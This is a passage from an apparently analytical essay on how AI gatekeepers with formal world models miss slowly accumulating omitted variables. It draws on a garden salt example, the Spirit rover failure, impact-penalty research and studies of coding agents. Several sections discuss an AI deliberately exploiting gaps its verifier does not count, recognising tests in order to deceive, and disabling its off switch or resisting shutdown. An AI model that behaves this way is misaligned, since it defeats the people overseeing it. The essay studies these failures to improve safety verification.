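The bound on the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a model error is found by multiplying the chances of avoiding an error at each step, given that there were none at earlier steps. Each of these chances must be at least 1 − ε, so ε has to remain valid at every step, after everything the earlier actions have changed. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition for all *n* steps, so their formula is correct. If we know only that each step has an error chance of at most ε, and not how errors at different steps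 depend on each other, the guaranteed chance of avoiding any error falls to 1 − *n*ε, which here is zero.

Finding an ε that satisfies the condition is difficult because engineers will usually estimate it early, while *z* is small. Suppose the chance of a model error at each step starts at 0.0001 and rises evenly to 0.0011 by step 10,000 as salt builds up. Over the first hundred steps the average is 0.000105, which no realistic test could tell apart from 0.0001. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 steps without an error is about 0.25%, compared with the 37% that engineers would calculate from a constant 0.0001.

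In the no-feedback case, the well becomes undrinkable even when ε is accurate. The accurate value is zero, so the bound correctly gives certainty about the bed, but it does not cover the well.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for rising error rates in a related setting, where the errors are an AI agent's own rather than a world model's. They asked language models to keep a running sum, looking up one number per turn in a list available to them. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, it should complete *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p<sup>t</sup>*. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of those tested without intermediate reasoning had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on instead of staying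 constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with invented ones and varied the share of errors in them. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Earlier mistakes stayed in the record and made later ones more likely, much as salt left by earlier waterings makes the water model less accurate. But models that reason before answering were not affected by their past mistakes.

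Data pooled from many tasks can hide such a rise. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, so its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao recounts that Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data behind this conclusion, success rates plotted against task length, can't support it.

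Suppose 50 gardens each have a 10% chance of failing each week and another 50 each have a 1% chance. In the first week, the average rate is 5.5%. After twenty weeks, most of the fragile gardens have failed, so the average among the survivors is about 2.2%, even though no garden has become safer. The average could fall even if every garden's risk were slowly rising.

Zhao's alternative is to run the same task repeatedly and measure how often two runs both succeed. For five leading models in one set of test results, this measure suggests that the average failure rate rises within a task rather than staying constant or falling. In a later set, whether the rate appears to rise depends on how the testers obtained the human times. Zhao also lists assumptions that the data cannot verify. The results are therefore weak evidence that failure rates rise in general, but a much stronger reason not to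 take ε from a pooled average that looks stable or improving.

### The Spirit rover, January 2004

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars in early January 2004 and stopped sending usable data on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. Reeves, the architect of the rover's software, and Neilson, who led the work on its fault protection, explain the cause in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A commercial software library kept a map of these files in the rover's working memory. When the rover deleted a file, the space in flash became free, but the file's entry stayed in the map. A later file in the same directory could reuse that entry, so the map never shrank, and it grew only when a directory held more files than it ever had before.

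The map started with 256 kilobytes. The engineers had set no maximum, so as it grew it took more of the rover's free memory, which was normally a little over 4 megabytes. It had been growing since launch. Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004) reports that many of the files controllers later removed dated from the flight to Mars.

Ground tests hadn't revealed the fault. Reeves and Neilson write that probably only a longer operational test would have revealed it, but that the schedule made a test of more than 11 sols impractical. The test rovers also held fewer files than Spirit already had on its first sol, because the rehearsals skipped some of the real flight's manoeuvres and radio sessions. Rayl (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, quotes Reeves as saying that the team had tested up to the largest number of files it thought the rover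 would ever produce. This was the wrong quantity to test against because it didn't include the entries for deleted files.

On sol 18, the rover was testing a motor that moves a mirror in one of its instruments. The test created many files recording the motion, so the map needed more memory, and there was none left. The program writing the files stopped, and a health monitor detected this and restarted the computer, as designed.

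Each restart cleared Spirit's working memory, which cures many computer faults, but Spirit then refilled it by rebuilding the map from the directories in flash, including the entries for deleted files. The next new file stopped the program again, and the monitor ordered another restart. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reports more than 130 restarts. The stopped program also blocked the file access that the shutdown routine needed, so Spirit couldn't switch itself off at night and drained its batteries.

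On sol 21, controllers sent a command that made the software ignore flash and start with an empty file system in working memory. They had to repeat this every morning. On sol 27 they deleted old files together with their directories, which did release the memory, and the rover started normally. They erased and rebuilt the whole flash file system on sol 32, and scientific work resumed the next day. From then on, the team had a rule to stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

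Spirit had no gatekeeper and no formal proofs, so it isn't evidence of how often a certified system would fail this way. But the mechanism is close to the feedback case. Ordinary, approved activities increased *z*, the memory taken up by the map. Nothing in normal operation reduced it, so λ was zero. The limit on *z* was the available memory, and once *z* reached it, everything the engineers were tracking was disrupted. Unlike in the formula, many new files added nothing to *z* because they reused old entries, so *z* grew in bursts when a directory exceeded its previous maximum.

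It is less clear that the variable was omitted. Some of the programmers knew that the map could take more memory and had planned to investigate. The rover was sending figures for its free memory, which had been falling since launch, and a rehearsal on Earth had shown the same trend. Nobody examined either set of figures until after the failure, and only a few people on the software team knew that the rover's figures existed. People therefore approved each day's activities without considering free memory, although the rover was reporting it.

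Dalrymple and colleagues want gatekeepers to have a trustworthy backup system that takes over when the world model proves wrong. Spirit's automatic backup was to restart, which failed because the accumulated quantity survived. Controllers regained control with a mode that didn't depend on that quantity. Designers can't deliberately make a backup independent of a variable nobody has thought of, but a backup that relies on as little as possible is more likely to be independent of it.

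### Effects that fade and harms without a threshold

Most effects fade, and enough fading keeps their total below the harmful limit. With λ = 0.03, a single agent could act forever without causing harm, so an omitted variable does not always reach its limit. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from their model's assumption that records of data exposure and tool use can only rise.

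But λ measures how much an effect fades between actions, so it shrinks when the system acts more often. An effect that loses 3% between daily actions loses only about 0.13% between hourly ones. If each hourly action still adds 0.02, *z* passes the limit at action 52, a little over two days after the start.

The formula also favors the objection by assuming that the loss grows in proportion to *z*. Some processes remove a fixed amount instead. If drainage removes 0.015 between actions however salty the soil is, each action after the first adds a net 0.005, and the total never levels off, reaching the limit at action 197. Someone has to measure which kind of fading applies to a particular variable.

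Another objection is that many quantities have no sharp limit. Trust doesn't vanish at a particular level, and one more gram of salt doesn't make drinkable water poisonous. If there is a sharp limit but its value is uncertain, the calculation gives a range for when the total reaches it. With λ = 0.01, the total reaches a limit of 0.5 at action 29 but never reaches a limit of 2, so whether any harm occurs can depend on which value is right.

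Even if harm increases smoothly, small steps may eventually become serious. Suppose the harm is *z*<sup>2</sup> and nothing fades. The first action adds 0.0004 to the harm and the fiftieth adds 0.0396, which is 99 times as much, although the two actions are identical and the gatekeeper approves them for the same reasons. An assessment based on the first action would badly underestimate the harm from the fiftieth.

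The objection is strongest when harm is proportional to *z*. Each action then does the same small amount of damage, whether it comes early or late, and there is no threshold where the harm suddenly jumps. A reviewer who knew about the salt could decide correctly each evening by weighing that watering's damage against its benefit. A gatekeeper whose world model contains only water can't make that comparison, because its model leaves out the damage.

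## Whether optimisation pushes effects into omitted variables

The amount added to *z* depends on which actions the AI system chooses. Suppose the garden has a rain barrel as well as a tap. Water from either keeps the bed between 10 and 30 litres, so the gatekeeper approves both, but only tap water contains salt. A system that pours 4 litres an evening and picks a source at random adds an average of 0.6 grams of salt each evening. If the barrel's pump makes rainwater slightly more expensive than tap water, a system that minimises cost will use the tap every time and add 1.2 grams.

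### Drift, cheap trades and exploitation

Picking at random produces *indifferent drift*. The salt is a by-product of watering and would build up about as fast under a clumsier system. The cost-minimiser makes a *cheap trade*. Its model leaves out salt, and it chooses the salty option because that option costs less, even if the saving is very small. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that a system whose objective covers only one aspect of its surroundings may disrupt the rest for even a tiny advantage. In *deliberate exploitation*, the system chooses the tap specifically because the verifier doesn't count salt.

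Cheap trades get worse as the system searches harder. Suppose each candidate plan moves *z* up or down by a random amount that averages zero and is typically 0.02, where the limit is 1. Suppose also that cheaper plans tend to be saltier, with a correlation of 0.5. If the system picks its plan without comparing costs, the ups and downs largely cancel. If it takes the cheapest of several approved candidates, it also tends to take a salty one. For bell-shaped distributions, the averages are:

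| Candidates compared | Average addition to *z* per action | Actions until *z* reaches 1, if nothing fades | Average long-run level of *z*, if 3% fades between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no steady rise | 0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | about 65 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.025 | about 40 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | about 31 | 1.08 |

With 3% fading, a system that compares a hundred candidates stays below the limit on average, while one that compares a thousand exceeds it, even though the gatekeeper and the available plans are the same. This result depends on the correlation between saltiness and cost. If the two were unrelated, every row would look like the top one, and if cheaper plans tended to be fresher, comparing more candidates would leave the soil less salty.

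An engineer who could measure the salt could tell the three sources apart by experiment. If the system compares more candidates, salt from drift builds up at the same rate, but salt from a cheap trade builds up faster. Making rainwater cheaper than tap water ends a cheap trade at once but doesn't affect a system that picks at random.

To test whether the system is deliberately exploiting the gap in its model, the engineer needs a different test, which is to let the system learn that someone has started recording the salt while keeping every price and approval rule the same. A cost-minimiser with no salt in its model would carry on as before. A system that was deliberately using the gap might switch to rainwater, which would be strong evidence of exploitation. If the system carried on, that would do little to rule out exploitation, because it might have worked out that the readings have no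 consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem for testing in general, since a deceptive system could recognise features that occur only in tests.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish failures that arise without an attacker from deliberate manipulation, because the two need different explanations even when they produce the same error. In the garden, they need different repairs too. Changing prices can stop a cheap trade, but a system that deliberately looks for gaps in the world model will look for another one.

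### Why an optimiser spends what its objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the standard mathematical treatment of these trades. It describes the world by *L* attributes, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>L</sub>*. (*L* is a count here, not the limit on *z*.) A person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute, so salt would enter as the freshness of the well, which falls as *z* rises.

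The attributes draw on a shared resource. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute, so it eventually becomes impossible to improve them all at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a continuous function that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and increases with each of those *J*. The robot then moves the world through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that, along the robot's route, the proxy eventually approaches its highest value over all feasible states. They call this complete optimisation.

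Theorem 1 says that if the world settles at some state *s*\*, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its floor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that at *s*\* some unmentioned attribute *k* is still above its floor.
2. Lower *k* slightly. Because *C* rises with every attribute, this frees some of the shared resource.
3. Use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute *j* slightly. The new state is still feasible.
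4. The proxy is now higher, because it rises with *j* and doesn't depend on *k*. So *s*\* did not have the highest possible proxy value, which contradicts complete optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is unsurprising and may even be harmless, since the floors might be tolerable. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition for unbounded loss. For every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set, so moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*.

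When the condition holds, complete optimisation of any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any chosen level *u* or below, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the proxy only approaches its highest value from time to time, utility falls that low repeatedly. When the condition fails, at least one proxy can be optimised along some route that avoids the loss.

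The proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees a maximum proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. If an omitted attribute is above its floor in the state that reaches this maximum, lowering it and raising a mentioned attribute gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value. The robot must eventually exceed that maximum, and every feasible state that does so has utility below *u*.

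A simple world shows why the condition is necessary. Let utility be *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, and let the constraint be *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 10. A robot that raises *s*<sub>1</sub> forever must lower *s*<sub>2</sub> just as fast, but the total can stay at 10, so the person loses nothing. For harm, the trade has to get worse as it goes on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses:

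(∂*U*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*) / (∂*C*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*)

They prove that the condition of Theorem 2 holds if the sensitivity of every attribute never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if the resources needed per unit increase in any attribute stay above some positive minimum.

### A recommender with four attributes

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares about advertising revenue *r*, quality of engagement *q*, variety of content *v*, and the well-being of the community *w*. Utility is the sum, and users' limited attention is the shared resource:

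*U* = *r* + *q* + *v* + *w*

*r*² + *q*² + *v*² + *w*² ≤ 100

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the designers put only *r* and *q* into the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high variety and well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. They also ran the simulation with every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the users ended worse off than they started.

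In an example simple enough to follow by hand, *r* and *q* start at 1, and *v* and *w* start at 7. Every floor is zero, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when the attribute isn't negative.

| *r* and *q*, each | *v* and *w*, each | Proxy, *r* + *q* | Utility, *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, optimising the incomplete proxy raises utility, as the designers wanted. By the third row, that gain is all lost. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.86 from utility, so most of the harm comes at the end, when the proxy has almost stopped rising and someone watching only the proxy would think the system was nearly finished.

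Utility can't fall below 14.14 on this route. For the unlimited loss in Theorem 2, the floors would have to be much lower, and the constraint would have to keep loosening as an attribute falls, which a sum of squares doesn't do. Both equations are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real platform. They show that the mechanism is possible and what it requires, but not how common it is.

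### When the world model supplies a constraint

Dalrymple and colleagues cite this work among their reasons for expecting a gap between what people specify and what they intend. But unlike the robot's proxy, a gatekeeper's world model and specification determine which actions the system may take. Any objective the system is trying to maximise comes from elsewhere.

Theorem 1's argument still holds after this change. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the system's output, *s*<sub>2</sub> a tracked safety margin that the specification requires to be at least 4, and *s*<sub>3</sub> the freshness of the well, which the world model omits. Suppose the squares of all three must again sum to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. A system that maximises output will hold *s*<sub>2</sub> at exactly 4 and let *s*<sub>3</sub>, which the specification doesn't protect, fall to zero. Its output will then be √84,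 or about 9.17.

The trade-off carries over. The system gains output by giving up freshness because the two share a resource. If they didn't, maximising output wouldn't affect the well, and if rainwater were the cheaper source, it would protect the well. So optimisation pushes an effect into *z* only when a larger *z* lets the system do better on something it is optimised for. This will often happen in practice, since using up clean water, people's patience or a common resource usually saves somebody money, but it depends on the case and doesn't follow from the theorem.

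The assumption of endless optimisation may not hold here. An operator could ask for an output of 8 and want no more. That uses 64 of the resource and the safety margin uses 16, so freshness can be as high as √20, about 4.5, and the system has no reason to lower it. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on a similar idea in a footnote. They say a safety specification may not contain an unbounded evaluation of the world's state, because it must be possible to satisfy the specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a system has fully met such a specification, the specification gives it no reason to keep optimising, unlike a reward that can always increase.

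This reply is right about the specification, but the task's score may still have no upper bound. A firm that runs a supply chain will usually want costs as low as the gatekeeper allows. Dalrymple has therefore also proposed bounding the score and capping a plan's target probability of success, for instance at 98%. Without that cap, a system in an uncertain world can always raise its chances of success a little by gaining more power.

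Even without an endless search, a bounded target can be demanding if it is close to the limit of what is feasible. If the operator asks for an output of 9 instead of 8, the highest possible freshness drops from 4.5 to 1.7.

A system without pressure may still drift. Once it has reached an output of 8, every level of freshness from zero to 4.5 meets its objective equally well, so it has no reason to lower or preserve freshness. The target is also bounded only within each evening. The garden system can meet it in full tonight, stop looking for improvements, and do the same on any number of later evenings.

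Optimisation also reduces safety margins. Salt caused only one of the two certified watering policies, the 32-litre one, to break the specification, and a system rewarded for storing as much water as possible would have chosen that policy. A constrained optimum tends to lie on the boundary of what the verifier allows, as *s*<sub>2</sub> did at exactly 4, and a small error in the world model matters most there.

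Wang and colleagues report that optimisation with learned world models can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. This can happen only in the feedback case. In the no-feedback case the predictions are correct, so only the trade-off can push effects into *z*.

Learning also affects which variables a world model leaves out. Wang and colleagues describe a family of models that predict only what a planner needs. MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and the value of positions without reconstructing what it observes. What such a model retains depends largely on the rewards and tasks in its training, so it is likely to leave out quantities unrelated to reward. By Theorem 1, a later optimiser can sacrifice these quantities. Using separate models for planning and verification would help only if their training differed enough that they left out different variables.

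### Revising the objective or holding the rest still

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to revise the proxy as the world changes. They prove that if the proxy includes the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot wastes no resources, then any rise in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the state stays close to the current one. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for variety and well-being, so the designers chose the right pair for the proxy. The sensitivities become equal when all four attributes reach 5. The designers should have stopped the system or changed the proxy at that point, and they did harm by continuing with the original one.

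A gatekeeper that approves short deployments, each with a fresh verification, gives people regular opportunities to make such a change. But whoever makes it has to know the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those outside the proxy. Someone who has never thought about community well-being, for example, won't notice that it has become the most important attribute.

The other remedy is to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility, and the overshoot disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that making a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is fundamentally difficult. Researchers on *impact penalties* have tried to approximate this remedy by reducing the system's reward when it changes its surroundings.

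### Penalising change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that most proposals have the same form. With letters changed to avoid a clash, it is

reward = task reward − *β* · *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the state the system has reached, *s′* is a *baseline* state to compare it with, *d* measures how far apart they are, and *β* sets how large the penalty for that difference is.

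Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by the places the system can no longer get to. Let *R*(*s*; *y*) be 1 if the system is already in state *y*, smaller the more steps it needs to get there, and 0 if it never can. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all *N* states *y*:

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> max(*R*(*s′*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

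Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum penalty.

Turner and colleagues use goals in place of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the system a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most it could still collect under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

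Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

which they then divide by a scaling term. The bars mean that gains count as well as losses. If only losses counted, a system could disable its off switch without charge, because staying on never reduces what it can achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, although nobody had told the agent that crates mattered. The full method, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, gave the best outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary learner failed three. In a separate check, five random rewards were enough. They explain that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so preserving the ability to achieve arbitrary goals also preserves the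 ability to achieve the one the designers forgot.

The random rewards were functions of the grid world's state, which included the position of the crate. The designers had left the crate out of the objective but kept it in the model, so the result does not show that the same holds for variables the model omits. If it did hold for them, it would solve much of the problem, since a gatekeeper could protect the well even if no one had thought of it.

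The model itself leaves out salt, so every *R* and every *Q<sub>i</sub>* has the same value for a fresh bed as for a salty one with the same amount of water, and the salt adds nothing to either penalty. In the no-feedback case this never changes. In the feedback case, a system that learns these values from experience may eventually revise them, because a salty bed dries out more slowly. But the revision applies equally to the baseline, which has the same state in the model, so it still adds nothing to the penalty for the waterings that caused it.

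Even a fuller model can miss an effect that is far from the agent. In the discussion below *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, Turner considers vases that an agent breaks on the other side of the planet. He writes that they will "never show up in optimal value calculations" because they don't affect what the agent itself can achieve. Much the same is true of the neighbour's well.

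### How a slow total passes a step-by-step comparison

Now suppose the model includes salt and *d* is the difference in salt between the two states. Each watering adds 0.02, none of that salt is lost, and the limit is 1. If the system did nothing, the salt would stay constant. The result then depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the comparison uses | Difference after *n* waterings |
|---|---|---|
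| Starting state | The world on the day the system started | 0.02*n* |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | 0.02*n* |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system had skipped only its last action | 0.02 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the fiftieth watering has the same penalty as the first, although it takes the well to its limit. A gatekeeper that refused any action with an impact above 0.05 would approve every watering.

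Subtracting the penalty from the reward doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose each watering is worth 1 and *β* is 10. The stepwise penalty is then 0.2 every evening, so watering is always worthwhile. Under the inaction baseline, the salt from one watering stays in the comparison and adds another 0.2 to the penalty every evening afterwards. With a hundred evenings to go, the first watering would add 20 in total, so the system would leave the bed dry until the last few evenings. An intermediate value of *β* would keep the salt just below the limit, but finding it requires knowing the limit, the salt per watering and the number of evenings.

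*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to avoid guessing the weight by adjusting it while the system runs, and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For the well, this could help only after someone had recorded salty water as an undesirable outcome, because until then every watering would look like a success.

Researchers moved to the stepwise baseline because the starting-state and inaction baselines both led to unwanted behaviour. The starting-state baseline penalises changes that the system didn't cause. In a grid world that Krakovna and colleagues built, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop anyone eating it. The inaction baseline led to *offsetting*. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt collected the reward and then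 put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. With the stepwise baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility did neither.

But the gardener would want the system to offset the salt. Vika points out that once an effect is under way, it becomes part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no incentive to undo it. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it again. In the garden, last year's salt is in both of the states being compared, so the system has no incentive to flush it out. Attainable utility preservation could even penalise the flushing, because it penalises change in either direction.

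Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the system only while the task stays done, so that it no longer gains by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks, such as watering a garden, have no point of completion. They also warn that a system that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to resist being switched off, and conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

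The stepwise comparison is even weaker when effects are delayed. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can disable its off switch at either of two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at once incurs a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actually being shut down would have given a penalty of 250 at their settings. To fix this, they compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing. In their experiments these ran to the ninth time step, but salt may take years to reach a well. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps but discount the distant ones. At a discount factor of 0.996 per evening, the value Turner and colleagues used for their rewards, an effect ten years away has less than a millionth of the weight of an immediate one.

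The stepwise baseline can sometimes catch slow accumulation. Suppose the model includes a sharp limit on salt in the well, and one auxiliary goal is to drink from the well. With one garden, the fiftieth watering removes an option that skipping it would have preserved, so the penalty jumps at that step and the system may stop just short of the limit. This fails when ten gardens share the well. With the 3% fading used earlier, the salt rises past the limit in the sixth round, from 0.94 to 1.11. It would still have reached 1.09 if any one system had skipped that round, so no system is penalised for the loss of the well.

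### Penalising divergence from the status quo

Dalrymple has proposed a broader penalty for the plans a gatekeeper would consider, because the easiest plan to find may involve seeking power or controlling things irrelevant to the task. The penalty increases with the difference between the whole course of the world under a plan and the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. Since the comparison runs from the beginning, it would include the accumulated total of any variable in the model, as the inaction baseline does, but variables outside the model would still add nothing to the penalty.

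Dalrymple notes that the penalty also gives a system an incentive to take control of irrelevant variables and hold them to their predicted course, which reduces its measured divergence. If the model predicts that the neighbour will draw 200 litres a week, the system could keep its score low by making sure that she does. His remedy is to leave human decisions uncertain in the Knightian sense, so that the status quo includes a range of things she might do. He expects that the best way to limit the largest possible divergence will then be to leave people alone. Whether he is right depends on how one defines divergence, and almost every useful action eventually changes countless details of the world.

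Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty for impact penalties in general. In a chaotic environment, any action leads to a very different state from inaction, so the system does nothing if *β* is large and can cause real harm if it is small. They discuss describing the world more coarsely as a possible solution, for instance by forecasting total demand in an online shop without modelling each customer. This can make the penalty usable, but it also leaves fewer variables and may remove the one that the penalty was meant to protect.

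A penalty on tracked variables can also make the problem worse. Suppose rainwater is now slightly cheaper than tap water, so without the penalty the system uses the barrel and adds no salt. The world model tracks electricity as well as water in the bed, and the barrel's pump is off in the status quo, so the penalty applies to running the pump. If the penalty is larger than the saving from using rainwater, the system switches to the tap and adds 1.2 grams of salt an evening.

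## Evidence from reputation, shared resources, human skill and ecological load

Each case below had a weaker check than a formal gatekeeper, such as a test suite, a clinical trial or an environmental review. People or software took actions that passed the check while something the check didn't cover built up. The cases can show that the garden's problem occurs in practice, and sometimes how fast it develops, but not how often it would happen to a system with real certificates. In several of them, the evidence for accumulation is also weaker than it first appears.

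### Email and the sender's reputation

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and send its sales email. The company checks each message separately to confirm that the recipient hasn't opted out and that the text makes no false claims. It doesn't check how many recipients mark the messages as spam, which the receiving email provider counts.

Google publicly tells senders to keep their Gmail spam rate, which it calculates daily, below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. The rate is the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam by hand, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. An agent that sends 20,000 messages a day has to stay under 20 complaints, and 60 would reach the upper limit. If each message has a one-in-500 chance of drawing a complaint, a reviewer would approve every message, but the day's rate would be twice the recommended maximum.

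This limit applies to a rate, which doesn't build up the way salt does. Extra messages don't raise the rate if people dislike them no more than the others, and the count restarts each day. The sender's reputation does persist, however. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that if a sender maintains a high spam rate, Gmail may classify more of its messages as spam. Email is therefore a feedback case, because messages the company approved earlier worsen its later delivery figures.

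Reputation can also be a shared variable. Several senders may use the same IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), and Google's *Email sender guidelines* states that the activity of any one of them affects the reputation of all. An agent whose own mail has drawn no complaints can therefore still have trouble getting it delivered. A small sender may not see the problem coming, because Google withholds dashboard data from domains with little traffic to protect its users' privacy.

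The causal link is unusually certain because Google both counts the complaints and imposes the penalty. But these pages document a rule, not a case of an AI agent ruining a company's reputation, and the two thresholds don't show how quickly a damaged reputation recovers.

### Code that later work builds on

Everyone who works on a codebase inherits what earlier contributors left there. Tests are the usual check on a change, but a change can pass them and still make the code harder to follow or break something no test covers.

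He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They found 806 GitHub projects with Cursor configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They compared how these projects changed with how 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor changed over the same months. This method, difference-in-differences, attributes to Cursor any change in the adopters beyond the change in the other group. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Cursor.

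In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The side effects lasted longer. After adoption, an automatic code checker gave on average 30% more warnings than expected, and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, was on average 42% higher.

Much of the increase in warnings came from there being more code, so a team that wrote equally fast by hand might have accumulated just as many. But code complexity was about 9% higher with Cursor even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each codebase.

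He and colleagues also found a feedback effect, in which projects with more complexity and more warnings went on to add fewer lines. They estimate that it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity, or a fivefold increase in warnings, to cancel out Cursor's boost to speed. The actual increases were far smaller, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the boost disappeared. The researchers think it more plausible that many developers became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

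For an observational study, this is fairly good causal evidence. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits (saved changes), as one would expect if Cursor caused them. But a configuration file doesn't show how much anyone used the tool, and projects in both groups may have used other AI tools. Most adoptions date from August 2024 to March 2025, so they involved much weaker models than those of late 2026. The month-by-month estimates cover only the first six months after adoption, which is long enough to show that the complexity persists but not whether it keeps growing.

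Benchmarks can follow newer agents through many rounds of work. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), *SlopCodeBench*, 15 agents wrote programs from scratch and then extended them over three to eight rounds, each time starting from the code they had left behind. The agents never saw the tests, and the best one passed all of them in only 14.8% of rounds. The benchmark also measures *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a weight:

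weight = (independent paths through the function) × √(lines of code in it)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. It rose in 77% of runs, by an average of 0.026 per round. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds because the agent kept adding branches to it.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled commits from 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of these, with a median increase of 0.005 per step. This rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' rate, because an agent's round adds one feature to a small, new program, while the step between two sampled commits may contain anything from a one-line fix to months of work on a mature program.

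Telling agents to avoid bloated code reduced erosion from the start, but in most cases erosion kept rising. With the instruction, average erosion for GPT 5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.21, though the model also passed fewer rounds. In the accumulation formula, the instruction lowered the initial value of *z* and had little effect on *b*, the amount each step adds.

### Tangled code or unnoticed errors

It isn't obvious that erosion harms later agents. One way to find out is to compare an agent that builds on its own work with one that starts each task from the human developers' code, as *SWE-Milestone* (2026) does. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates in that benchmark fell from 80% to 38%. They could have fallen because the agents' code was harder to extend or because it contained errors that later tasks inherited.

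Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations using sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and the same tests, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

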